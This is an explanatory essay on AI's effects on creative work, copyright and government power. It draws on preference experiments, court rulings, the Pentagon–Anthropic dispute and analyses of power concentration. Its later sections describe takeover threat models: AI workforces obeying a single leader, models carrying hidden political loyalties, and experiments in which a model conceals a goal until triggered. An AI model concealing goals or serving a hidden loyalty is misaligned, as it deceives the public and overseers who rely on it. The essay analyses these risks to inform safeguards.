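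Whether readers prefer AI text to human writing depends largely on how people use the model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing compared passages by expert writers with AI imitations of established authors. They preferred the human passages when the AI system had received only instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on each author's complete works. After this, readers with the same kind of training favoured the AI text for its style and, by a smaller margin, for its quality. General readers with a college education favoured it more strongly. AI detectors flagged 97 per cent of the texts produced by prompting but only 3 per cent of those produced after fine-tuning, so a publisher could not rely on a detector to find the latter.

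### Does the label change what people think?

Researchers test whether people object to AI as such by keeping the work the same and changing only the label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote about a bus journey in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or a dream.

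| Labels shown | People choosing the AI passage | AI models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the first row is only of historical interest. The differences between the rows are more useful, because they measure the effect of the label. Swapping the labels increased how often people chose the AI passage by 13.7 percentage points, and how often the models chose it by 34.3. Some of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's fame, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, on AI models only, and found the same bias.

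The models' stronger bias matters when they are used to select work. If a magazine used a language model to sort submissions and required authors to declare any use of AI, the model might reject authors who admitted using it and accept stories made with just as much AI from authors who lied.

The largest set of label experiments found a smaller effect on people. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to the business school Michigan Ross. The samples came from early versions of ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. An earlier version of the research, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no meaningful effect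 for short stories.

A newer and much smaller experiment had too few participants to detect a penalty of the size that Raj and colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who thought a human had written the story rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average, and those who knew it came from AI rated it 4.52. That difference of about 4 per cent is close to the drop in the earlier study, but it could be chance. Readers who saw no label gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.37, which is hard to explain as a dislike of AI.

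Labels had a much clearer effect on how much work people thought a story had taken. Readers typically estimated 148 minutes if they believed a person wrote it and 6 minutes if they believed an AI did. Those who estimated more time also tended to enjoy the story more, although this doesn't prove that the perceived effort caused the enjoyment.

An experiment on music suggests that a label can help human work without harming AI work. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners' average rating for liking was 3.15 when the label said the music came from a soundtrack, 2.87 when it said AI and 2.89 when there was no label. The AI label made no difference compared with no label, and neither label changed how intense people found the music's emotion.

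Surveys show stronger opposition than these experiments do. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of 9,000 people want labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 60 per cent would keep fully AI-generated tracks out of the main charts. Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of streaming users say they would skip such a track without listening. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate, in which interest in AI music fell between May and November and about a third of people were indifferent.

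People's behaviour is less consistent. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. These were different groups of people, and a large library could easily include one such track. Still, many listeners evidently keep AI songs without knowing it. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other, but become much less attached to the artists.

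### Better stories that resemble one another

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what people produce, caused by many of them using the same or similar AI systems. In the classic experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had received ideas from AI.

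| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with writing alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with writing alone | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. With five ideas, the low scorers' stories rose by 10.7 per cent in novelty and by up to 22.6 per cent in readers' enjoyment, which brought them level with those of the most creative writers.

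The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each story into a list of numbers, so that stories with related content get similar lists. The increase of 0.87 points is about a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was 8.1 points. The increase probably came from writers anchoring on the AI ideas, since those who could get one wrote stories about 5 per cent closer to the AI ideas than other writers did.

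Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers as a whole get less variety. The finding has held up with other tasks. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay did.

Newer models still produce less varied ideas than people do. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people and a recent version of the open model Qwen3 why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, another that a cloud is passing, and a third that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from the model all involved dark matter drifting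 across the galaxy.

Nguyen and colleagues also show how variety depends on the share of people who use AI. Let *x* be that share, *H* the average difference between two unaided works, *A* the average difference between two AI-assisted works, and *C* the average difference between one of each. Then the variety of the whole collection is

*D* = (1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*C*.

The three terms cover the cases where two works drawn at random are both unaided, both assisted, or one of each. In the following invented example, *H* is 1 and *A* is 0.4.

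| Share using AI | Variety if *C* = 0.9 | Variety if *C* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Variety falls slowly at first and then faster, so early studies of a new tool could easily miss the problem. If *C* is greater than *H*, a little AI use even adds variety, because the AI works are unlike anything people were already making. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, variety generally declined as more people used AI. It declined most when people copied the AI system's answer, which was also the option that gave the highest quality for the least effort.

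In image-making, by contrast, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that people who adopted image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. At first, a small group of Midjourney users contributed most of the new ideas. After the release of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and modify, the ideas came from a wider range of people. The adopters chose to use AI, so they may have been more inventive to begin with. But the result also fits the last column of the table, where a new technique adds variety while relatively few people use it.

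How people work with AI also affects how varied their writing is. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let participants use GPT-5-mini freely to write either a short story or an advertisement for a camera. Almost everyone asked for a complete draft, but few submitted it unchanged. The AI system's first drafts were 43 per cent more similar to one another than the final versions, on measures of meaning and style. Participants who could win a bonus for originality wrote more varied advertisements than those paid for technical quality, mainly by using less of the AI text. The effect on stories was too small to be sure of, and people with AI wrote less varied work than people without it in both tasks. Those who relied most on AI text also reported more experience with AI, so practice alone probably won't restore variety.

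Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested at which stage of writing a story a person makes the most difference. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at every stage. Stories from all-AI chains scored higher for creativity but were less varied than those from all-human chains. A human planner made the stories more varied without lowering their creativity scores, and the variety remained after the later AI stages. A human reviser also added variety but lowered the creativity scores. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, while people more often cut or transformed it. This supports the advice to write down one's own ideas before consulting a chatbot, at least for short stories by non-professional writers.

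### Do people now talk like chatbots?

AI can change culture even among people who aren't using it at that moment. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous", "swift" and "boast", and counted them in recordings from before and after its release in November 2022. The revised version of the study covers about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Use of these words rose abruptly after the release.

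Some speakers may have been reading scripts written by ChatGPT, as some politicians apparently do in parliament. The podcasts are better evidence because conversation is mostly unscripted. Even there, a word may have spread from person to person, or been growing more popular anyway. To account for this, the study compares the words with similar ones that ChatGPT does not favour.

The finding matters more as evidence that people pick up habits from models than for the few fashionable words themselves, which do little harm. People might pick up opinions or ways of telling a story in the same way, and those are harder to count. Future models will also learn from recordings and texts by people who have adopted these habits, so they could learn earlier models' quirks as if they were part of human culture.

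### Who counts as the author?

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture with his software named as its only author, and the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, a federal appeals court agreed with the office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human, mainly because much of the Copyright Act makes no sense for machines. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years and passes to the author's heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

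The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute to a work to own the copyright, because Thaler had claimed none of the authorship for himself. The Copyright Office addressed this in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that people can own what they write themselves and the creative way they select, arrange or alter AI material, but that prompts alone are not enough with present technology. A songwriter who writes the words and has AI compose the tune owns the words, but if she only types "a sad song about eviction" and publishes the result, others may be free to copy it.

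The office reasons that a prompt expresses an idea, while the software determines how to carry it out and may do so differently each time. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, has challenged this view in court. His supporters can point out that photographers own their pictures although they don't control every detail of the scene. The comparison is reasonable if someone rejects hundreds of images in pursuit of a particular one, but not if they accept the first image the software produces.

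### Who gets paid for the training data?

A model that generates songs is trained on songs that people wrote. In the United States, the main legal question is whether copying those songs for training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The table lists the main rulings of 2025.

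| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US, February) | A company could not claim fair use for training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, June) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, June) | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence that training harmed their market |
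| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK, November) | An image model that stores no copies of pictures is not itself an illegal copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, November) | OpenAI infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them |

The judges in the two American cases about books disagreed on the most important question, whether competition from AI works could make training illegal. They sat in the same court and ruled two days apart. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances if authors could prove that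 AI works were flooding their market. The Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, in a draft of the third part of its report.

The experiment with fine-tuned models supplies some of the evidence that Chhabria found missing. It shows that readers can prefer an imitation by a model trained on an author's books to one by an expert human imitator, but not that anyone would buy the imitation instead of the author's next novel. In music, Deezer's figures suggest that few listeners currently choose AI-generated tracks over human ones, since the many uploaded to the service have attracted little real listening.

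Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Authors often have to split the payment with their publishers. The money compensates them for piracy, not training, so under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys and scans one copy of each book might owe nothing beyond the purchase price.

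Record companies have begun to license their catalogues to AI song generators. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. The companies said that artists could choose whether to take part, but did not publish the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell how much money musicians will receive. Copyright covers works and recordings but not a performer's voice or face, which need other legal protection. This is why the lawsuit in Albania over Diella's likeness is mainly about personal data.

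Labels could help audiences support the artists they want to. According to Music Business Worldwide, the record-industry bodies RIAA and IFPI are campaigning for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" labels, which artists, record companies and distributors would apply voluntarily. Fraudsters have no reason to label their music, and honest musicians who do so risk lower ratings, much like scientists who admit to using a chatbot. Apple Music, Qobuz and Deezer therefore have their own tagging systems, and TIDAL also blocks royalties for fully AI-generated tracks. Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) reports that YouTube Music has introduced a label too. Deezer's planned filter will not cover AI-assisted songs, which are harder to detect.

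The EU AI Act goes further than voluntary labels by requiring developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the audience's enjoyment. These rules don't require anyone to disclose which artists' work was used to train the model that made a song.

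### More creators or fewer artists?

The best argument for AI in culture is that it lets more people take part. It can help people with little writing skill produce stories that others enjoy, as it did for the less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. AI can also make ambitious work affordable. Netflix used it to show a building collapsing in its Argentine series *El Eternauta*. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that the sequence took a tenth of the usual time and would otherwise have been too expensive for the series. Countries and communities with small film industries could benefit most. In Deezer's survey, 61 per cent of Brazilian respondents agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent overall.

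The argument against using AI this way is that the money saved would have been somebody's income. A special effects studio, for example, could have been paid for weeks of work on that building. A study for CISAC, which represents authors' societies around the world, estimates that AI could put nearly a quarter of music creators' income at risk by 2028, or as much as 4 billion euros. This is a projection, and CISAC's members would gain from rules that made AI companies pay. But 69 per cent of the people in Deezer's survey see fully AI-generated music as a threat to artists' livelihoods.

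Artists may lose more to AI in commissioned work than in streaming. Fans of a particular singer won't readily accept a substitute, and Lanternier's remark about weak attachment to AI artists suggests that this loyalty is hard to copy. A company that needs background music for a training video has no such loyalty. Many musicians, illustrators and translators live on commissions of this kind while they develop their own work, so if AI takes over the commissions, fewer people may be able to afford to become artists, even though AI makes it easier to create something.

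More creators do not guarantee more variety either. If a million new songwriters all accept the first draft from the same model, they will produce more songs but fewer kinds of song, much as research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics. The experiments suggest that much of the variety would survive if songwriters brought their own plans and used different models. Lanternier thinks AI music that people really choose to play should earn royalties. Where the royalty pool is fixed, that money comes out of other musicians' share, so how a service divides the pool will help determine which kind of songwriter it encourages.

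## How could these roles concentrate power?

AI systems in these roles could concentrate power in four ways. The few companies that supply the models could gain influence over the institutions that depend on them. Ministries that use the same model could all make the same mistake at once. Rulers could replace officials who might refuse an order with software that obeys. And states and cultural industries could slowly stop needing people, which would give them less reason to serve people. The first two are possible with today's chatbots, but the other two mostly depend on far more capable systems, so the evidence for them is weaker.

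### Dependence on a few suppliers

A supplier has power over a ministry that uses its model for important work, can't quickly replace it and can't change how the supplier trained it. Suppose the housing ministry has relied on one company's model for three years and has built its instructions, tests and staff training around it. If the company raises the price, forbids a use or releases a new version that gives different advice about rents, the ministry has to accept the change or spend months moving to a competitor. The British government moved closer to this kind of dependence when it closed Redbox, its own chatbot, and turned to Microsoft and Google.

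Unlike spreadsheet software, a language model suggests which options a minister should consider, and its training can tilt those suggestions even if nobody at the company intended it. There is good reason to doubt that a supplier would slant them deliberately. Governments have depended on a few software companies for decades, and those companies have rarely used this to steer policy, partly because they would risk losing a large customer.

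### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed that a government and an AI company can each hold power over the other. In autumn 2025, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

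On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and exclude it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a danger to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as Defense, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

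The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance, obeyed within days by ending or suspending their use of Claude. None of them had been involved in the disagreement, which was about weapons and surveillance.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the designation before her. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority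 Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second law as not requiring hostile intent by the supplier. The dissenting judge thought the law did require such intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

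Anthropic had leverage because its product was good and hard to replace. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior defence official wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. The government had more leverage because it could end most of the company's federal business in a week. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Hegseth could also tell the company that its competitors had never raised such concerns.

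The best case for the department is that a general can't plan an operation around software that might refuse to work, and voters can't remove a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier of critical software creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. On the other side, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk too. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials think the ruling discourages developers from adopting safeguards and lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour.

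According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Civilian ministries have a milder version of the same problem. The housing ministry can read everything the model writes, but it can't remove a tendency that came from training.

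A ministry can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping its instructions and test cases in a form that works with any model, and by rehearsing a change of supplier once a year. Legislatures should decide which uses to forbid. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, permission for "all lawful uses" would not cover it, and neither a company nor a defence secretary would have to decide whether to allow it.

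### What could a slanted adviser achieve?

The damage a supplier could do depends on how persuasive its model is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

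| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen and prepared for the topics, and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Of the participants who had opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers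 at getting people to donate real money to a children's charity.

The AI system's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters.

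These results don't show that any government has a slanted adviser. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, the participants were not ministers, and a minister also hears from people who disagree. AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who already knew more about a topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But an adviser that drafts briefings has far more than 14 minutes to influence a minister, and ministries want it to supply a lot of relevant information quickly. If it could choose which true facts to include, it could slant a briefing without lying.

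The experiments also suggest that a ministry could take an easy precaution by capping the length of AI-written briefings and giving equal space to the case against the recommendation. It should also test the model for slant, starting with questions in which the supplier has a stake, such as whether to regulate AI companies or which cloud service to buy. If one supplier's model consistently gives answers that favour that supplier and three competitors' models do not, the ministry has good reason to look more closely.

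### When every ministry makes the same mistake

Power can also become concentrated in a model that nobody is trying to misuse. Suppose five ministries each ask an AI adviser about a rent subsidy, and each adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five advisers will be wrong together in one case in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the ministries all use the same model, this can rise to one case in ten.

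Different models fall somewhere in between. For a rough estimate, assume that in a share *c* of cases the five advisers behave like a single model, and that in the rest they err independently. The chance that all five are wrong is then

*P* = *c* × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1⁵,

and *c* is also the correlation between any two advisers' errors.

| Correlation between errors | All five wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
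| 0.01 | 1 in 990 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even a small correlation between the advisers' errors removes most of the protection. The formula is pessimistic, because it assumes that a shared error always affects all five advisers. A standard alternative, the beta-binomial distribution, instead treats some questions as harder than others for every model. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives about a 1 in 1,600 chance that all five are wrong, which is still about 60 times the chance with independent errors.

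Real models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. In one collection of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of those questions.

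The evidence from law is closer to government work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority in 98 per cent of cases. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

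Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine. The answer key could be wrong in such a case. These studies also used multiple-choice questions and measured how often models that fail give the same answer, which isn't quite the *c* in the formula. Nobody has published a value of *c* for policy advice, but it would be reckless to assume that it is close to zero for models from the leading companies.

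Human advisers share errors too, since economists in five ministries may have studied at the same university and learned the same theory of rents. Sharing a model also makes it less likely that any ministry will be wrong in a given case. If each adviser is wrong in one case in ten, at least one of the five ministries will be wrong in 41 per cent of cases with independent advisers, compared with 10 per cent with a shared model. The average number of wrong ministries per case is 0.5 either way. A shared model therefore suits decisions where each ministry's mistake does separate harm and someone can correct it later. It is dangerous where ministries are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, as when the finance ministry checks the housing ministry's forecast.

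Buying five models instead of one therefore helps less than it seems, as it did with hypotheses in materials science. Using different methods is likely to help more. The finance ministry could have an economist make her own forecast before she sees the AI system's, or base its check on a survey of landlords that the housing ministry didn't use. The ministries could also roughly estimate *c* for their own work by running their models on 200 old cases with known outcomes and counting how often the models fail together.

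### Rulers who no longer need officials

A ruler who gives an improper order usually has to find people willing to carry it out. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the two refusals had shown the public that something was wrong, and pressure on Nixon grew.

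Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do all of these jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help, even in an established democracy. The paper identifies three dangers.

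One way is through a workforce of AI systems that obeys a single leader. A president might install AI systems throughout the government and require them to put his instructions first, with minimal checks on whether those instructions are legal. Or an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict. In either case, the systems could be introduced without anyone planning a coup.

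Another danger is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the public but favours a particular person or group when it matters. If developers use such a system to help build its successors, the loyalty could spread to systems in many institutions. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can conceal a goal until certain conditions arise, but nobody has found a hidden political loyalty in a system a government uses.

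The last danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to an AI system that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They could also use it to find weak points in a constitution.

Forethought acknowledges that all three dangers require AI far more capable than today's, and that people disagree about whether and when it will arrive. The UAE's plan to issue Cabinet decisions with the support of AI agents shows that governments want to automate some of this work, but drafting decisions is a much smaller task than replacing an army.

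A deeper objection is that officials' freedom to refuse isn't always good for democracy. Civil servants can obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike the elected government, and frightened officials often carry out illegal orders. An AI system that reliably followed the law might resist a dictator better than people who have families and incomes to protect. Forethought partly agrees, since it expects strong pressure to make government AI follow the law. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders have an interest in weakening this requirement, and that some orders are harmful without being clearly illegal. An AI system that follows the law also needs someone to tell it what the law means, and the requirement protects very little if that person is the president's own lawyer.

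They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, write similar limits into government contracts, and have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to take power. A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards, so they want governments to adopt them before anyone is tempted to stage a coup.

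The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was an early test of limits written into contracts, and the limits fared badly. Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, somewhat as the attorney general's refusal did in 1973. But the government could look for a more willing supplier, as Nixon found a more willing official, and under the appeals court's ruling it can also exclude the supplier that refused. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's limits were the right ones. Suppliers' power is a danger when they give advice, but it can be a protection when a ruler asks for something terrible. Contracts are a poor place to settle what the limits should be, because the public can't vote on the terms and usually can't read them.

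### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and a music industry needs musicians and listeners. If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, each institution would have a reason to use them, and people would lose bargaining power even if they kept all their formal rights.

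On this argument, competition might also make the process hard to stop. A company that kept its staff could lose to one that replaced them with AI, and a country that kept people in its army could fear a neighbour that used machines. The losses could also reinforce one another. The owners of the AI systems would have more money to spend on politics and culture, and could use it to oppose rules that would share the gains.

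Governments that get most of their money from oil offer a partial comparison. Some political scientists think that rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to listen to them. Others dispute how strong this effect is. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that institutions can protect people who are no longer economically necessary, if those institutions are strong before the money arrives.

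So far there is little sign of this process in these roles. Streaming services receive huge numbers of AI songs, but people play few of them. Ministers still need officials to check briefings, and the most capable research systems still need people to decide which results are worth having. A sceptic could add that pensioners do little paid work but have great political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that votes lose their influence when voters are no longer useful. They could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work, and that there has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone's work matters.

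They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI in certain roles, and taxing the income AI produces. Measurement would be a good start, because it doesn't require agreement about how serious the danger is. A government could publish each year what share of its tax revenue comes from wages, how many decisions took effect without a person's approval, and how often officials changed what an AI system proposed. If all three figures indicated declining human influence over ten years, parliament would have a warning of a gradual change that no single scandal would reveal.

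### Who gets the best research systems?

Unequal access could concentrate power in science sooner. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model the company had not released, so mathematicians elsewhere had to compete with the model or check its work without being able to use it. Companies can have good reasons for holding a model back. Anthropic briefed government officials before making Mythos available outside the company, then offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. But whoever has such a model first can also choose which problems it works on.

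Even when everyone can buy the same AI system, those with more money can use it more. Suppose an automated study has a 5 per cent chance of producing a result worth publishing. A university group that can afford ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such result. A company that can afford 1,000 attempts can expect about 50, although someone will have to find them among about 950 failures. Repeated attempts could also be used to mislead government. An association of landlords could commission 100 automated analyses of the rent subsidy and publish only the three that found it harmful, while a tenants' group could afford only one analysis.

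Experts keep some of their power for now. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places research systems on a five-level scale, from work done entirely by people to work done by AI alone. It puts most current systems at or below the middle level, where AI carries out substantial tasks but people decide whether to accept the results. Automation works best where results are quick to check, so a rich laboratory's advantage should be largest in fields such as mathematics and software.

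Small groups can already run open-source systems such as the AI Scientist, and public funders could buy computing time for them, just as they pay for telescopes. Some researchers want a public register of hypotheses for AI scientists, which would help with the landlords' 97 missing analyses. If journals and ministries accepted only studies registered before they began, readers could at least see how many registered studies were never published.

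### Will institutions change slowly enough to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform institutions suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. The last step is usually slow. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

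Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very intelligent system has little power unless someone gives it access to a bank account, control of an army or the authority to sign orders, and people can refuse to do so. They oppose policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few trusted developers, partly because such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to mistakes and misuse.

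Evidence from British government is mixed on how quickly AI spreads. In most government organisations, only a minority of staff report that AI saves them an hour a week, which suggests slow adoption. But AI-written text spread through parliamentary speeches within about two years. Writing tools spread quickly because officials and politicians can start using them without permission, whereas giving a system formal authority takes laws, contracts and budgets.

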